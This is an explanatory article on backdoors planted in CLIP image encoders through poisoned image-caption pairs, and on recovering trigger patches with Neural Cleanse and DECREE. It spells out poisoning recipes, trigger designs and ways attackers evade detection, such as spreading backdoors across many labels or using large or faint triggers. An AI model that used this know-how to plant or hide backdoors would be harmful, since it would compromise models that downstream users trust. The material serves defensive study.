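# Recovering Backdoor Trigger Patches by Optimisation, and Why a Recovered Patch Can Miss the Real Backdoor

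## Backdoors in image encoders and the patterns that trigger them

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, is a convenient example because people download it and use it to sort photographs without training it further. A backdoored copy labels ordinary photographs about as well as the original does, but it nearly always labels a photograph "banana" if there is a small square of random noise somewhere in it.

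In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) built this model by training the public CLIP further on 500,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a dataset collected from the web. In 1,500 of those pairs (0.3%), they stamped the noise square on the image and gave it a caption containing the word "banana".

The noise square is the *planted trigger*, the pattern that the attacker trained the model to respond to. "Banana" is the *target label*, the class or caption that the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images. *Clean accuracy* (CA) is accuracy on images without any trigger. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of images carrying the planted trigger that the model assigns to the target label, usually excluding photographs that really show bananas. Abdelraheem and colleagues measured both on the 50,000 validation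 images of ImageNet-1K, a standard test with a thousand classes. Clean accuracy fell from 63.34% in the original model to 61.69% in the backdoored one, and the ASR was 84.48%. In a larger version of CLIP, the same attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and reached an ASR of 99.93%. Because clean accuracy falls so little, someone who tests either backdoored model on ordinary photographs will see nothing alarming.

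### How poisoned pairs plant the trigger

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns an image into a vector, its *embedding*, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector in the same space. Training is contrastive, which means that it pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image embeddings $I_j$ and caption embeddings $T_j$, all scaled to length one, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write the loss as

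$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{k}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that CLIP learns along with everything else. The loss is low when each image lies nearer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption nearer to its own image.

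This formula does not depend on whether a caption is true. If a street scene containing a noise square is captioned "a photo of a banana", training moves the scene's embedding towards those of bananas. Other poisoned images might show a wedding or a dog. The square is the only feature these pictures share, so it is the only one that predicts the caption, and the easiest way to lower the loss on all of them is to let the square override the rest of the picture.

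Bansal and colleagues measured this in the embeddings of 500 ImageNet photographs and a triggered copy of each. They calculated the distance between original and copy as two minus twice their cosine similarity, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average distance was 0.4 in a clean CLIP model and 1.62 in a poisoned one, equivalent to cosine similarities of 0.8 and about 0.19. In the poisoned model, the triggered copies also formed a separate cluster, away from the original photographs.

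In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to backdoor models of this kind, and they reached an ASR of about 50% by poisoning only one pair in ten thousand. They also noticed a problem that ordinary classifiers don't have. The loss on a poisoned pair falls if the image moves towards the caption, but it also falls if the caption moves towards the image, which is useless to an attacker who wants a compromised image encoder. They therefore used many different captions that mention the target, because moving all of those captions is harder than changing the response to one patch.

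Carlini and Terzis confirmed that an attacker can also target the text encoder. Most work still puts the trigger in the image, and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) gives a practical reason: images are generally easier to poison than text in training sets scraped from the web.

### Why an encoder has no labels to scan

During training, nobody gives CLIP a list of classes. The user supplies one afterwards by writing a caption for each class, typically "a photo of a" followed by the class name. With $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder and $t_1,\dots,t_K$ for the captions, the probability of class $i$ for an image $x$ is

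$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

and the predicted class is simply the caption whose embedding makes the smallest angle with that of the image. The literature calls this zero-shot classification. Replace the captions and the same encoder becomes a different classifier. If the list has no banana on it, a triggered photograph goes to whichever caption happens to lie nearest.

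The attacker controls the embedding, but the label also depends on the classifier on top of the encoder, so the backdoor can fail when that classifier changes. One alternative to captions is a linear probe, where the user freezes the encoder and trains a simple linear classifier on its embeddings. When Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on 50,000 clean ImageNet images in *BadCLIP*, the ASR of a noise-patch backdoor fell from 96.34% with captions to 0.18% with the probe. In a similar test by Bansal and colleagues, the ASR was still 89.81%. The results may differ because poisoning affected Bansal and colleagues' model more deeply, since they trained it from scratch on poisoned data, while Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that was already trained.

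This makes the backdoor harder to detect. For an ordinary classifier, a scanner such as Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that sends images to each label, and flags a label if its pattern is suspiciously small. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on an encoder in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and trained three classifiers on the compromised encoder. Neural Cleanse gave the house-number classifier an anomaly score of 2.18, just over its threshold of 2. It gave a classifier for everyday objects 1.23 and one for traffic signs 1.49, so a defender who scanned either of those would have declared the encoder clean.

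Feng and colleagues add that with zero-shot classification there is no classifier to scan. For CLIP that seems a little strong, since anyone who has the text encoder can build a classifier from a thousand captions. However, the defender has to guess which captions might cover the attacker's target. "Banana" happens to be an ImageNet class, but an attacker can choose a target that isn't. Many systems also use only CLIP's image encoder, for example to process images for a multimodal chatbot, and so have no text encoder for building a classifier from captions. Feng and colleagues instead propose DECREE, which works on the embeddings and needs no labels.

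### What each trigger does to the pixels

Five triggers recur in the experiments on CLIP. Some overwrite only a small area of the picture, while others alter the whole picture slightly. The settings below come from Abdelraheem and colleagues, who took most of them from Bansal and colleagues. Images are 224 pixels on each side, and colour values run from 0 to 1.

BadNets is the noise square from the opening example. It measures 16 × 16 pixels, the attacker draws each pixel from a standard normal distribution, and the square goes to a random position in each image. (Carlini and Terzis used a square of the same size with a checkerboard in it.)

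The trigger in BadCLIP (dual-embedding), the attack of Liang and colleagues, is also a 16 × 16 square, which *Supplementary Material of "BadCLIP"* (2024) places in the middle of the image. Liang and colleagues first optimise the patch against the clean CLIP, starting from noise and using gradient descent over 50 passes through about 10,000 photographs. They adjust the patch so that adding it to a photograph moves the photograph's embedding away from its original position and towards the embeddings of captions about bananas and real pictures of bananas. They then poison the training pairs in the usual way. Because the clean model already associates the finished patch with bananas, the poisoning needs to change the weights very little. Liang and colleagues designed the attack this way because a small change is harder for existing defences to detect and undo.

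Blended covers the entire image with a faint layer of noise. Each pixel of the result is

$$x' = 0.8\,x + 0.2\,n$$

where $n$ is random noise, uniform between 0 and 1. The photograph stays perfectly recognisable, somewhat greyer and grainier.

SIG adds a sine wave instead:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x+N,\,0,\,1), \qquad N_{c,i,j}=\frac{60}{255}\sin\!\left(2\pi\,\frac{6j}{224}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the colour channel, $i$ the row and $j$ the column. The wave depends only on $j$, so it is the same in every row and channel. It produces six soft vertical bands of lighter and darker image, each a little over 37 pixels wide. The clipping only keeps values within the valid range.

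WaNet warps the image instead of adding a pattern to it, moving its content by small amounts according to a grid of displacements (224 control points a side, warping strength 1). The effect on each pixel depends on the pixels next to it, so the warp changes almost nothing in plain sky but a good deal along the edge of a roof. There is therefore no fixed set of colour values that could be copied from one warped photograph to another.

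| Trigger | Operation | Share of pixels it can alter | Largest change to one colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | replaces a square | 0.5% | no fixed limit |
| BadCLIP (dual-embedding) | replaces a square | 0.5% | no fixed limit |
| Blended | mixes in noise | 100% | 0.2 |
| SIG | adds a wave | 100% | about 0.235 |
| WaNet | displaces content | 100% | depends on the surroundings |

Faint triggers can be more effective than visible ones. In the smaller CLIP model of Abdelraheem and colleagues, Blended reached an ASR of 99.67%, SIG 99.01% and WaNet 93.12%, compared with 84.48% for the visible square. Clean accuracy was a little above 61% in every case.

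For a defender searching for a small patch, the division in the table matters more than the success rates. The planted trigger of a BadNets model is a small patch, so a good enough search could in principle find it or something close to it. The triggers planted by Blended, SIG and WaNet are not small patches, so the search can at best return a patch with a similar effect on the embedding, and that effect may or may not come from the backdoor. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction between patch-like and pervasive triggers. They assume that backdoors are static, meaning that the pattern does not change from image to image, and universal, meaning that it works on images of every class but the target.

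Results reported under the same attack name may not involve exactly the same trigger. For the Blended attack, the supplement to Liang and colleagues' paper describes noise drawn from a normal distribution, while Bansal and colleagues use a uniform one.

The name BadCLIP is even more confusing, because two unrelated attacks share it. Bai, Gao and colleagues released their *BadCLIP* as a preprint in 2023 and presented it at CVPR 2024, the same computer-vision conference where Liang and colleagues presented the other. The attack by Bai and colleagues, best called BadCLIP (prompt-learning), leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. The attacker trains a small extra network that produces part of the caption for each image, as a vector rather than words. The trigger, faint noise spread over the whole image, is trained together with this network. When the noise is present, the image and caption embeddings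 both shift so that the image matches the attacker's target class. A scan of the image encoder cannot find this backdoor, since the encoder is identical to the public one. A further attack, *BadCLIP++* (2026), uses a trigger that resembles a QR code. The defences discussed below face the dual-embedding BadCLIP of Liang and colleagues.

### What the defender has to work with

In the usual scenario, an attacker publishes a compromised model and someone else downloads it. Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker controlled the training. An attacker can also create a backdoor just by slipping poisoned pairs into a public dataset that an honest developer then trains on.

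The defender has all the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients, which show how any image's embedding would change if a given pixel changed. The defender also has some clean images, though not necessarily from the model's training data. Feng and colleagues allow for limited or no access to that data.

The defender does not have the trigger or the target label, and may not know that an attack occurred. Abdelraheem and colleagues separately treat the easier case, in which someone has already detected the attack and can provide examples with the real trigger. Research on unlearning (removing specific behaviour from a trained model) often assumes this easier case.

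Without the trigger, the defender can measure clean accuracy but not ASR, because measuring ASR requires adding the planted trigger to images and counting how often the attack succeeds. Clean accuracy may not reveal the backdoor, since a model with a 99% ASR can score within two points of a model with no backdoor. The defender also can't assume the attacker is unaware of the defences. The attacker loses control of the model once it is released, but before then can read the papers on detection and choose a trigger to evade those methods.

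## How a patch is recovered by optimisation

Trigger inversion reverses ordinary training, which adjusts a model's weights to fit a fixed set of images. The defender freezes the weights and uses gradient descent to adjust a pattern until the model behaves as if its trigger were present. The resulting pattern is the *recovered patch*. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) still describes trigger inversion as a common countermeasure and notes that current methods typically search the full pixel space. Neural Cleanse, which scans classifiers, and DECREE, which scans encoders, both do this. DECREE takes most of its method from Neural Cleanse, so this section describes Neural Cleanse first.

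### The mask and the pattern

A search over pixels has to settle where the patch goes and what colours it has. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, use a separate variable for each. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. Stamping them on an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

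where $i$ is the row, $j$ the column and $c$ the colour channel. A mask value of 1 means that the pattern replaces the photograph at that pixel, and a value of 0 leaves the photograph alone. At 0.5 the two mix equally, so a colour value of 0.9 under a pattern value of 0.1 becomes 0.5. All three colour channels of a pixel share one mask value, and every image gets the same mask and the same pattern.

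An attacker who pastes a square onto a picture uses a mask containing only zeros and ones. The search also allows values in between, because gradient descent works by making small changes, which are impossible if each mask value must be either zero or one.

The size of a patch is the L1 norm of its mask, $\|m\|_1=\sum_{i,j}|m_{i,j}|$. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of replaced pixels, while a half-transparent pixel counts as half. During the search, a penalty on the L1 norm pushes every mask value down with the same force, however small the value already is, so many values reach zero and the patch shrinks to a limited set of pixels. A penalty on the squares of the values would weaken as they got smaller and would tend to leave a faint haze over the whole picture.

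The formula can reproduce some planted triggers exactly. A BadNets square in a fixed position corresponds to a mask with 256 ones. Blended noise, if it is the same each time, corresponds to a mask of 0.2 everywhere, with a norm of about 10,035 on a 224 × 224 image. However, SIG adds a wave without fading the photograph underneath, and WaNet moves the photograph's content around. No single mask and pattern can reproduce either trigger on all images.

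The mask and the pattern also interfere with each other during optimisation. Changing the pattern at a pixel alters the stamped image only in proportion to the mask value there, so where the mask is close to zero, the gradient provides almost no information about which colour would work. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) replaces the product of mask and pattern with a single set of pixel changes, which produces a much smoother loss surface than that of Neural Cleanse.

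### One search for every label

Neural Cleanse rests on a simple bound. Suppose a planted trigger of size $|T|$ sends every image to the target label $t$. Let $\delta_k$ be the size of the smallest patch that sends images of all other classes to label $k$. Then

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{k\neq t}\delta_k$$

The first inequality holds by definition, since the trigger is itself a patch that moves images into the target class. The second is an empirical assumption. Wang and colleagues expect that without a backdoor, it takes a much larger change to move every kind of image into one class, and that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will keep the trigger small.

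The defender doesn't know $t$, so the method treats each label in turn as the possible target. For label $k$, it looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(k, f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier gives label $k$ a high probability. The first term favours patches that make the classifier output $k$, and the second favours small patches. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the classifier still assigns label $k$ to more than 99% of the clean images when the patch is added. They use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and report similar results whether $X$ comes from the training data or from held-out test images.

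A classifier with $K$ labels thus yields $K$ recovered patches, one for each label, whether or not it has a backdoor. A large enough patch can make any classifier output any label, so the evidence for a backdoor has to come from comparing the patches' sizes, not from finding a patch that works.

### The outlier test

Let $s_k$ be the size of the patch for label $k$ and $\tilde{s}$ the median of all these sizes. The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median of the distances $|s_k-\tilde{s}|$. It measures how much the sizes usually vary, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The *anomaly index* of a label is

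$$A_k=\frac{|s_k-\tilde{s}|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large patches, because those only show that a label is hard to reach.

The code published with *Neural Cleanse* includes a backdoored traffic-sign classifier and the result of scanning it. The median patch size is 64.47 and the scaled MAD is 13.24. Label 33 has a patch of size 16.12, so its index is

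$$\frac{64.47-16.12}{13.24}\approx 3.65$$

and it is the only label flagged. The images have 1,024 pixels. Sending them to a typical label means replacing the equivalent of about 6% of the picture, while label 33 takes about 1.6%.

Wang and colleagues scanned six backdoored classifiers and the matching clean ones. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. They say that a label with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. That is generous, because if the sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of ordinary labels would fall that far below the median by chance, or roughly one label in a model with 43 classes and 29 in a model with 1,283. They did wrongly flag 23 labels in a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, but they flagged none in the clean version, so chance under a normal distribution can't fully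 explain the false flags.

The outlier test looks for labels with unusually small patches, so an attacker can defeat it by planting backdoors for many labels. Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for several labels of a traffic-sign classifier. Once more than eight of the 43 labels had one, the test had great difficulty finding them because the median and the MAD no longer described the clean labels. The searches themselves still recovered small patches for all the affected labels.

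A large trigger can escape detection because its recovered patch may be no smaller than those of the clean labels. In the traffic-sign model, this happened when the planted white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit varies between models because it depends on the size of the clean labels' patches. Those patches were bigger in the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, so Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image.

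Running one search per label also takes time. The traffic-sign model takes about ten minutes. The face-recognition model took an average of 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for all labels, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a full scan of some larger models would take up to 17 days. They found that the first few steps of a search roughly indicate the final patch size. They therefore stopped every search early and finished only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and another 100 random labels, which were used to estimate the spread. This reduced the face-recognition scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and barely changed the anomaly index (3.92 instead of 3.91).

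### Scanning an encoder through a classifier

To use Neural Cleanse on an encoder, the defender has to put a classifier on top, and the result depends on which classifier they choose. Feng and colleagues trained three classifiers on one backdoored encoder. Only the house-number classifier, whose labels included the attacker's target, scored above the threshold.

The misses with the other two are a little puzzling. Triggered images all get nearly the same embedding, and a classifier has to assign that embedding to some label, even if the label has nothing to do with house numbers, so one might expect Neural Cleanse to find a small patch for that label. Feng and colleagues don't examine why no such patch stood out. Perhaps the embedding lay close to the border between several classes, so that small differences between the images still scattered them over more than one label. A patch that sends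 99% of images to a single label would then have to be larger than the planted trigger. Some clean labels of these classifiers may also have been easy to reach, which would make a small patch less unusual.

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when the right label is on the list. In a separate test on encoders with the same kind of target, it missed one backdoored encoder.

### The dense area

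Feng and colleagues avoid the choice of classifier by looking at the embeddings themselves. They took 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and computed the average cosine similarity between their embeddings, with and without the planted trigger:

| Encoder | Images without trigger | Images with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

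Without the trigger, both encoders spread out the embeddings of different pictures in much the same way. Stamping the trigger on the pictures makes their embeddings slightly more similar even in the clean encoder, because every picture now contains the same white square. In the backdoored encoder, the square makes the rest of the picture almost irrelevant, so the embeddings collapse into one small region. Feng and colleagues call this region the *dense area*, and it contains the attacker's target.

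Triggered images also cluster together in the features of ordinary classifiers. In *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022) plotted the internal features of classifiers under five attacks, and the triggered images formed a separate cluster in each. In three of the attacks, this cluster split into ten smaller ones matching the ten original classes, so the features still carried some information about what the picture showed. The dense area in Feng and colleagues' encoder is a more extreme case, with much less information about the original picture left.

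Feng and colleagues also observed that the dense area sits close to the clusters of clean images and that a small change to the pixels can reach it. In a clean encoder, they expect that only a large change can give different images similar embeddings. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest patch that gives all images nearly the same embedding, wherever that embedding lies.

### A loss without a target

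Let $E$ be the encoder and $x'_1,\dots,x'_N$ a batch of clean images, all stamped with the same mask and pattern. DECREE's loss is the negative of their average pairwise cosine similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)$$

The double sum includes each image paired with itself, and those pairs always have a similarity of 1. With DECREE's batches of 128 images, these pairs are 128 of the 16,384 terms, so they make very little difference.

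The sum can also be written more simply. If $u_p$ is the embedding of $x'_p$ scaled to length one, the cosine of two embeddings is the dot product of the scaled vectors, and therefore

$$-\mathcal{L}=\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}u_p\Big\|^2$$

The average similarity is the squared length of the mean embedding. The mean has length one when all the embeddings point the same way, and is shorter when they point in different directions and partly cancel. Neural Cleanse needs a target label before it can start, but DECREE needs neither labels nor captions, because its loss doesn't favour any direction and the embeddings can gather anywhere. But this also means the loss doesn't reveal the attacker's target.

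### Three embeddings by hand

Suppose an encoder produces two-dimensional embeddings of length one. Each embedding is then determined by its angle, and the similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. In this example, a photograph of a dog is at 0°, one of a car is at 60° and one of a house is at 120°.

The dog and the car are 60° apart, as are the car and the house, and $\cos 60°=0.5$. The dog and the house are 120° apart, with a cosine of −0.5. Each of these pairs occurs twice in the double sum, and the three self-pairs contribute 1 each:

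$$\frac{3+2(0.5)+2(0.5)+2(-0.5)}{9}=\frac{4}{9}\approx 0.444$$

Now suppose the encoder has a backdoor whose dense area lies around 60°, and that a patch of 30 pixels moves the three images to 53°, 60° and 67°. Neighbouring embeddings are 7° apart ($\cos 7°\approx 0.9925$), and the outer two are 14° apart ($\cos 14°\approx 0.9703$). The average becomes

$$\frac{3+4(0.9925)+2(0.9703)}{9}\approx 0.990$$

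so the loss has gone from −0.444 to −0.990. With only three images, self-pairs make up a third of the sum and lift the first figure a good deal. Without them, the average before stamping would be 0.167.

Different patches would give different averages. The table continues the invented example for images of 32 × 32 pixels and adds a clean encoder that starts from the same three angles. The spread is how far the outer two embeddings are from the middle one.

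| Pixels replaced | Backdoored: spread | Backdoored: average similarity | Clean: spread | Clean: average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0.444 | 60° | 0.444 |
| 10 | 20° | 0.921 | 58° | 0.471 |
| 30 | 7° | 0.990 | 55° | 0.512 |
| 300 | 1° | 0.9998 | 20° | 0.921 |
| 600 | 0.5° | 0.9999 | 7° | 0.990 |

A search that only maximised similarity would choose the 600-pixel patch for both encoders. But in the backdoored encoder, the first 30 pixels produce nearly all of the gain, and the next 270 add less than 0.01. In the clean encoder, similarity rises slowly and becomes high only once the patch covers more than half of the picture. To reach a similarity of 0.99, the patch needs 30 pixels in the backdoored encoder and 600 in the clean one.

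### The constraint and the search

DECREE sets exactly this kind of bar. It minimises the patch size subject to a limit on the loss:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \|m\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathcal{L}<\beta,\qquad \beta=-0.99$$

The average similarity must therefore exceed 0.99. In Feng and colleagues' measurement, the planted trigger reached 0.9904, so it would have barely passed. If another attack's trigger produces less similarity among the triggered images, it may fall below the threshold, and the recovered patch then has to produce more similarity than the planted trigger did.

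The original paper has a slip in its notation. Feng and colleagues define the mask as the share of the original pixel that the image *retains*, so that 0 means "replaced", and then minimise its norm. Taken literally, the formula would reward a patch that replaces the whole picture, because all images would then be identical, with an average similarity of exactly 1 and a mask norm of zero, whichever encoder was under test. The CVPR version has the same formulas. Feng and colleagues' explanation makes clear that they want a small patch, and the formula matches that aim if 1 means "replaced", as in Neural Cleanse.

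The constraint alone can't detect a backdoor, because a patch that covers the whole picture satisfies it for any encoder. A search on a clean encoder also ends with a patch that satisfies the constraint, but if Feng and colleagues are right, that patch is much bigger than the one found on a backdoored encoder.

One run of DECREE goes through these steps:

1. Start with a random mask and a random pattern.
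2. Take a batch of clean images and stamp the current patch on all of them.
3. Pass the stamped images through the frozen encoder and compute the average pairwise similarity of the embeddings.
4. Use the gradients to adjust the mask and the pattern, so that the mask gets smaller while the average similarity stays above 0.99.
5. Repeat with further batches, then record the final patch and the norm of its mask.

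In their paper, Feng and colleagues state the constraint in step 4 but not how they enforce it. One could again use a weighted sum and adjust the weight as Neural Cleanse does, putting more weight on similarity when it drops below 0.99 and more on size when similarity is well above that. In the notes to their code, they list the Neural Cleanse code among the work that inspired it.

The problem has many local solutions, and gradient descent may settle in one that isn't the best. The size of the recovered patch is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest patch that meets the constraint for the images in the search. If the search ends with a 600-pixel patch, a smaller one may still exist.

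### The images that the search needs

The clean images need no labels. Feng and colleagues assume that the defender has less than 10% of the encoder's training data or, failing that, a *shadow dataset* from some other source. They argue that the choice matters little because the attack ties the trigger to one embedding regardless of what else is in the picture. In one experiment, they used images from STL-10, another collection of everyday objects, to search encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and could still tell backdoored encoders from clean ones. They had to use a shadow dataset for CLIP because OpenAI never released its training images.

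The optimisation needs very few images. Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000, which gave recovered masks with an average norm of 113.99 for encoders backdoored with a white 10 × 10 square. The average was 106.59 with 100 images and 105.2 with 50. The slight decrease makes sense, because a patch that has to work on fewer images can be a little smaller.

### The PL1 score

A mask norm of 114 would be large for a 32 × 32 image and tiny for one of 224 × 224. To compare encoders with different input sizes, Feng and colleagues divide the norm by the largest L1 norm that an input can have:

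$$PL^1(E)=\frac{\|m\|_1}{\max_x\|x\|_1}$$

The *normalised patch size*, or PL1, is the mask norm divided by the largest norm an input can have. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a completely white image has the largest norm, which equals height times width times three channels. For a 32 × 32 image, that is 3,072, so the mask norm of 113.99 gives a PL1 of 0.037. DECREE classifies an encoder as backdoored if its PL1 is below 0.1. This rule was correct for nearly all of the 444 encoders in Feng and colleagues' tests.

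The mask has one value per pixel, 1,024 in all, but the denominator of PL1 counts every pixel three times, once per channel. The paper doesn't specify whether Feng and colleagues also count each mask value three times. If they do, PL1 is the share of the picture that the patch covers, and the threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a tenth of the picture. If they count each mask value once, the highest possible score is a third, and 0.1 corresponds to 30% of the picture.

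The same ambiguity affects the example, in which the planted square has 100 pixels. A norm of 113.99 is equivalent to about 38 fully replaced pixels if each colour channel is counted separately, and about 114 if not. Counting per channel fits the paper's comments better, because the paper treats the threshold as a limit on the share of the image that a trigger can occupy, and explains the low scores by saying that the encoder learns only part of the trigger. The ambiguity doesn't affect the ranking of encoders of the same kind, as long as every norm is computed the same way.

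### What a scan costs

In Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, DECREE took an average of 0.26 minutes per encoder for ResNet18, a small image network, and 0.33 minutes for the somewhat larger ResNet34. Neural Cleanse took 4.75 and 9.71 minutes on the same encoders, after more than an hour of training the house-number classifier that it scans.

Much of the time saved comes from running fewer searches, since the house-number classifier has ten labels and DECREE runs only one search. Feng and colleagues give timings only for these small networks and 32 × 32 images. CLIP's images have 49 times as many pixels and its encoders are larger, so a scan will take longer. DECREE still needs only one search, whereas Neural Cleanse would need a thousand to cover the ImageNet captions.

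## Inferring a backdoor from the size of the recovered patch

DECREE classifies an encoder as backdoored when its normalised patch size (PL1) is below 0.1. The reasoning behind this rule has three steps:

1. A backdoored encoder has a dense area, and a small patch is enough to move images into it.
2. A clean encoder has no such area, so only a large patch can give different images nearly the same embedding.
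3. A small recovered patch is therefore a sign of a backdoor.

Inferring a backdoor from a small recovered patch requires only the claim that clean encoders never yield one. The claim about backdoored encoders matters when the recovered patch is large. To declare the encoder safe in that case, a defender has to assume that any backdoor would have made a small patch possible and that the search would have found it.

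### When a backdoor leaves a small patch to find

Feng and colleagues tested how the planted trigger affects the size of the recovered patch. In encoders for 32 × 32 images, they planted white squares covering 2.4% to 19.1% of the image. PL1 rose only from 0.012 to 0.049, so the recovered patch grew more slowly than the planted trigger. The position of a 10 × 10 square had little effect on PL1 (0.037 to 0.044), but its colour had a large one. Green and purple squares gave 0.082 and 0.081, more than twice the value for a white square and not far below the threshold. A square with a random texture gave 0.016.

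Among the example patches in their appendix, the planted 10 × 10 square has a norm of 300, three times its number of pixels, so they presumably count each mask value once per colour channel, and PL1 is the share of the picture that the patch covers. By that count, the patch recovered for the white square is less than half the size of the planted one.

On larger images, the recovered patch was bigger than the planted trigger. For 224 × 224 images, Feng and colleagues planted a 24 × 24 square, with a norm of 1,728 over three channels. The recovered patches in their three examples have norms between 7,932 and 8,193. They attribute DECREE's low scores to the encoder learning only part of the trigger, but that can't explain a recovered patch more than four times the size of the planted one. Perhaps the planted square didn't quite raise the average similarity above 0.99 in these encoders, or the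 search settled in a poor local solution. The scores were still only about 0.053, so DECREE flagged the encoders. With a larger planted trigger, the same overshoot might have taken the scores over the threshold.

There is also a gap between a successful attack and a dense area. Let $u_p$ be the embeddings of the triggered images, scaled to length one, and let $t$ be a vector of length one pointing at the attacker's target. If the average cosine between the $u_p$ and $t$ is $a>0$, then the average pairwise similarity satisfies

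$$-\mathcal{L}=\|\bar{u}\|^2\ \ge\ (\bar{u}\cdot t)^2=a^2$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the $u_p$. This guarantees a similarity of 0.99 only if $a$ is at least 0.995, which corresponds to an angle of about 6° from the target. Zero-shot classification is much less demanding, since the target's caption only has to be nearer than the other captions. With $a=0.9$, the average similarity could be as low as 0.81 while every triggered image still gets the target label.

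BadCLIP (dual-embedding) might be an example of this gap. According to Abdelraheem and colleagues, Liang and colleagues reported that DECREE fails to detect it. Yet a planted patch covering only 0.5% of the picture produces the target label. Either that patch doesn't bring the embeddings close enough together to meet DECREE's constraint, or DECREE's search doesn't find it.

### How small a clean encoder's patch can be

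The claim about clean encoders is empirical. Nothing in contrastive training rules out a small pattern that makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for different pictures, and unattacked models can have *natural backdoors*, small patterns that reliably push them to one output. DECREE's reliability depends on how often a clean encoder has a pattern small enough to score below 0.1.

Feng and colleagues show one clean and one backdoored example for each kind of encoder they tested:

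| Encoder and training data | Clean: PL1 | Backdoored: PL1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 3.3 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 0.118 | 0.045 | 2.6 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.191 | 0.043 | 4.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.111 | 0.053 | 2.1 |
| ResNet50, CLIP | 0.167 | 0.054 | 3.1 |

The backdoored encoders all score about 0.05, but the clean ones vary a good deal, and the clean ImageNet encoder is only just above the threshold. If the search on that encoder had found a slightly smaller patch, the result could have been a false alarm.

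Feng and colleagues justify the threshold with results from backdoored encoders. All their planted squares, up to 19.1% of the picture, gave scores below 0.1, and they argue that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed wouldn't use a trigger covering more than 20%. This is a reason not to set the threshold lower, but it doesn't show that clean encoders will score above 0.1, which depends on the architecture and the training data.

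### The test on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues ran DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, using the threshold of 0.1 throughout. They tested three kinds of attack: one that gave an image-only encoder a target picture, one that gave CLIP's image encoder a target picture, and one that gave CLIP's image encoder a set of target captions. For each kind, the target was a priority road sign, the digit one or a truck. Together with the different architectures and training sets, this made 18 settings.

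DECREE classified every encoder correctly in 14 of the 18 settings. Its accuracy was 96.7% in three others and 87.5% in the weakest. Overall, it missed three of the 333 backdoored encoders and flagged two of the 111 clean ones. Both false alarms were among the 30 clean ResNet18 encoders. These encoders are counted again for each of the three targets, so the same two false alarms account for all three 96.7% results.

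The three misses were all CLIP encoders with captions about the digit one as the target. Feng and colleagues suggest that triggered images are less concentrated when the target is many captions than when it is a single picture. That may be part of the reason, but DECREE detected all 24 encoders whose targets were captions about trucks or priority signs, and those attacks used the same list of caption templates.

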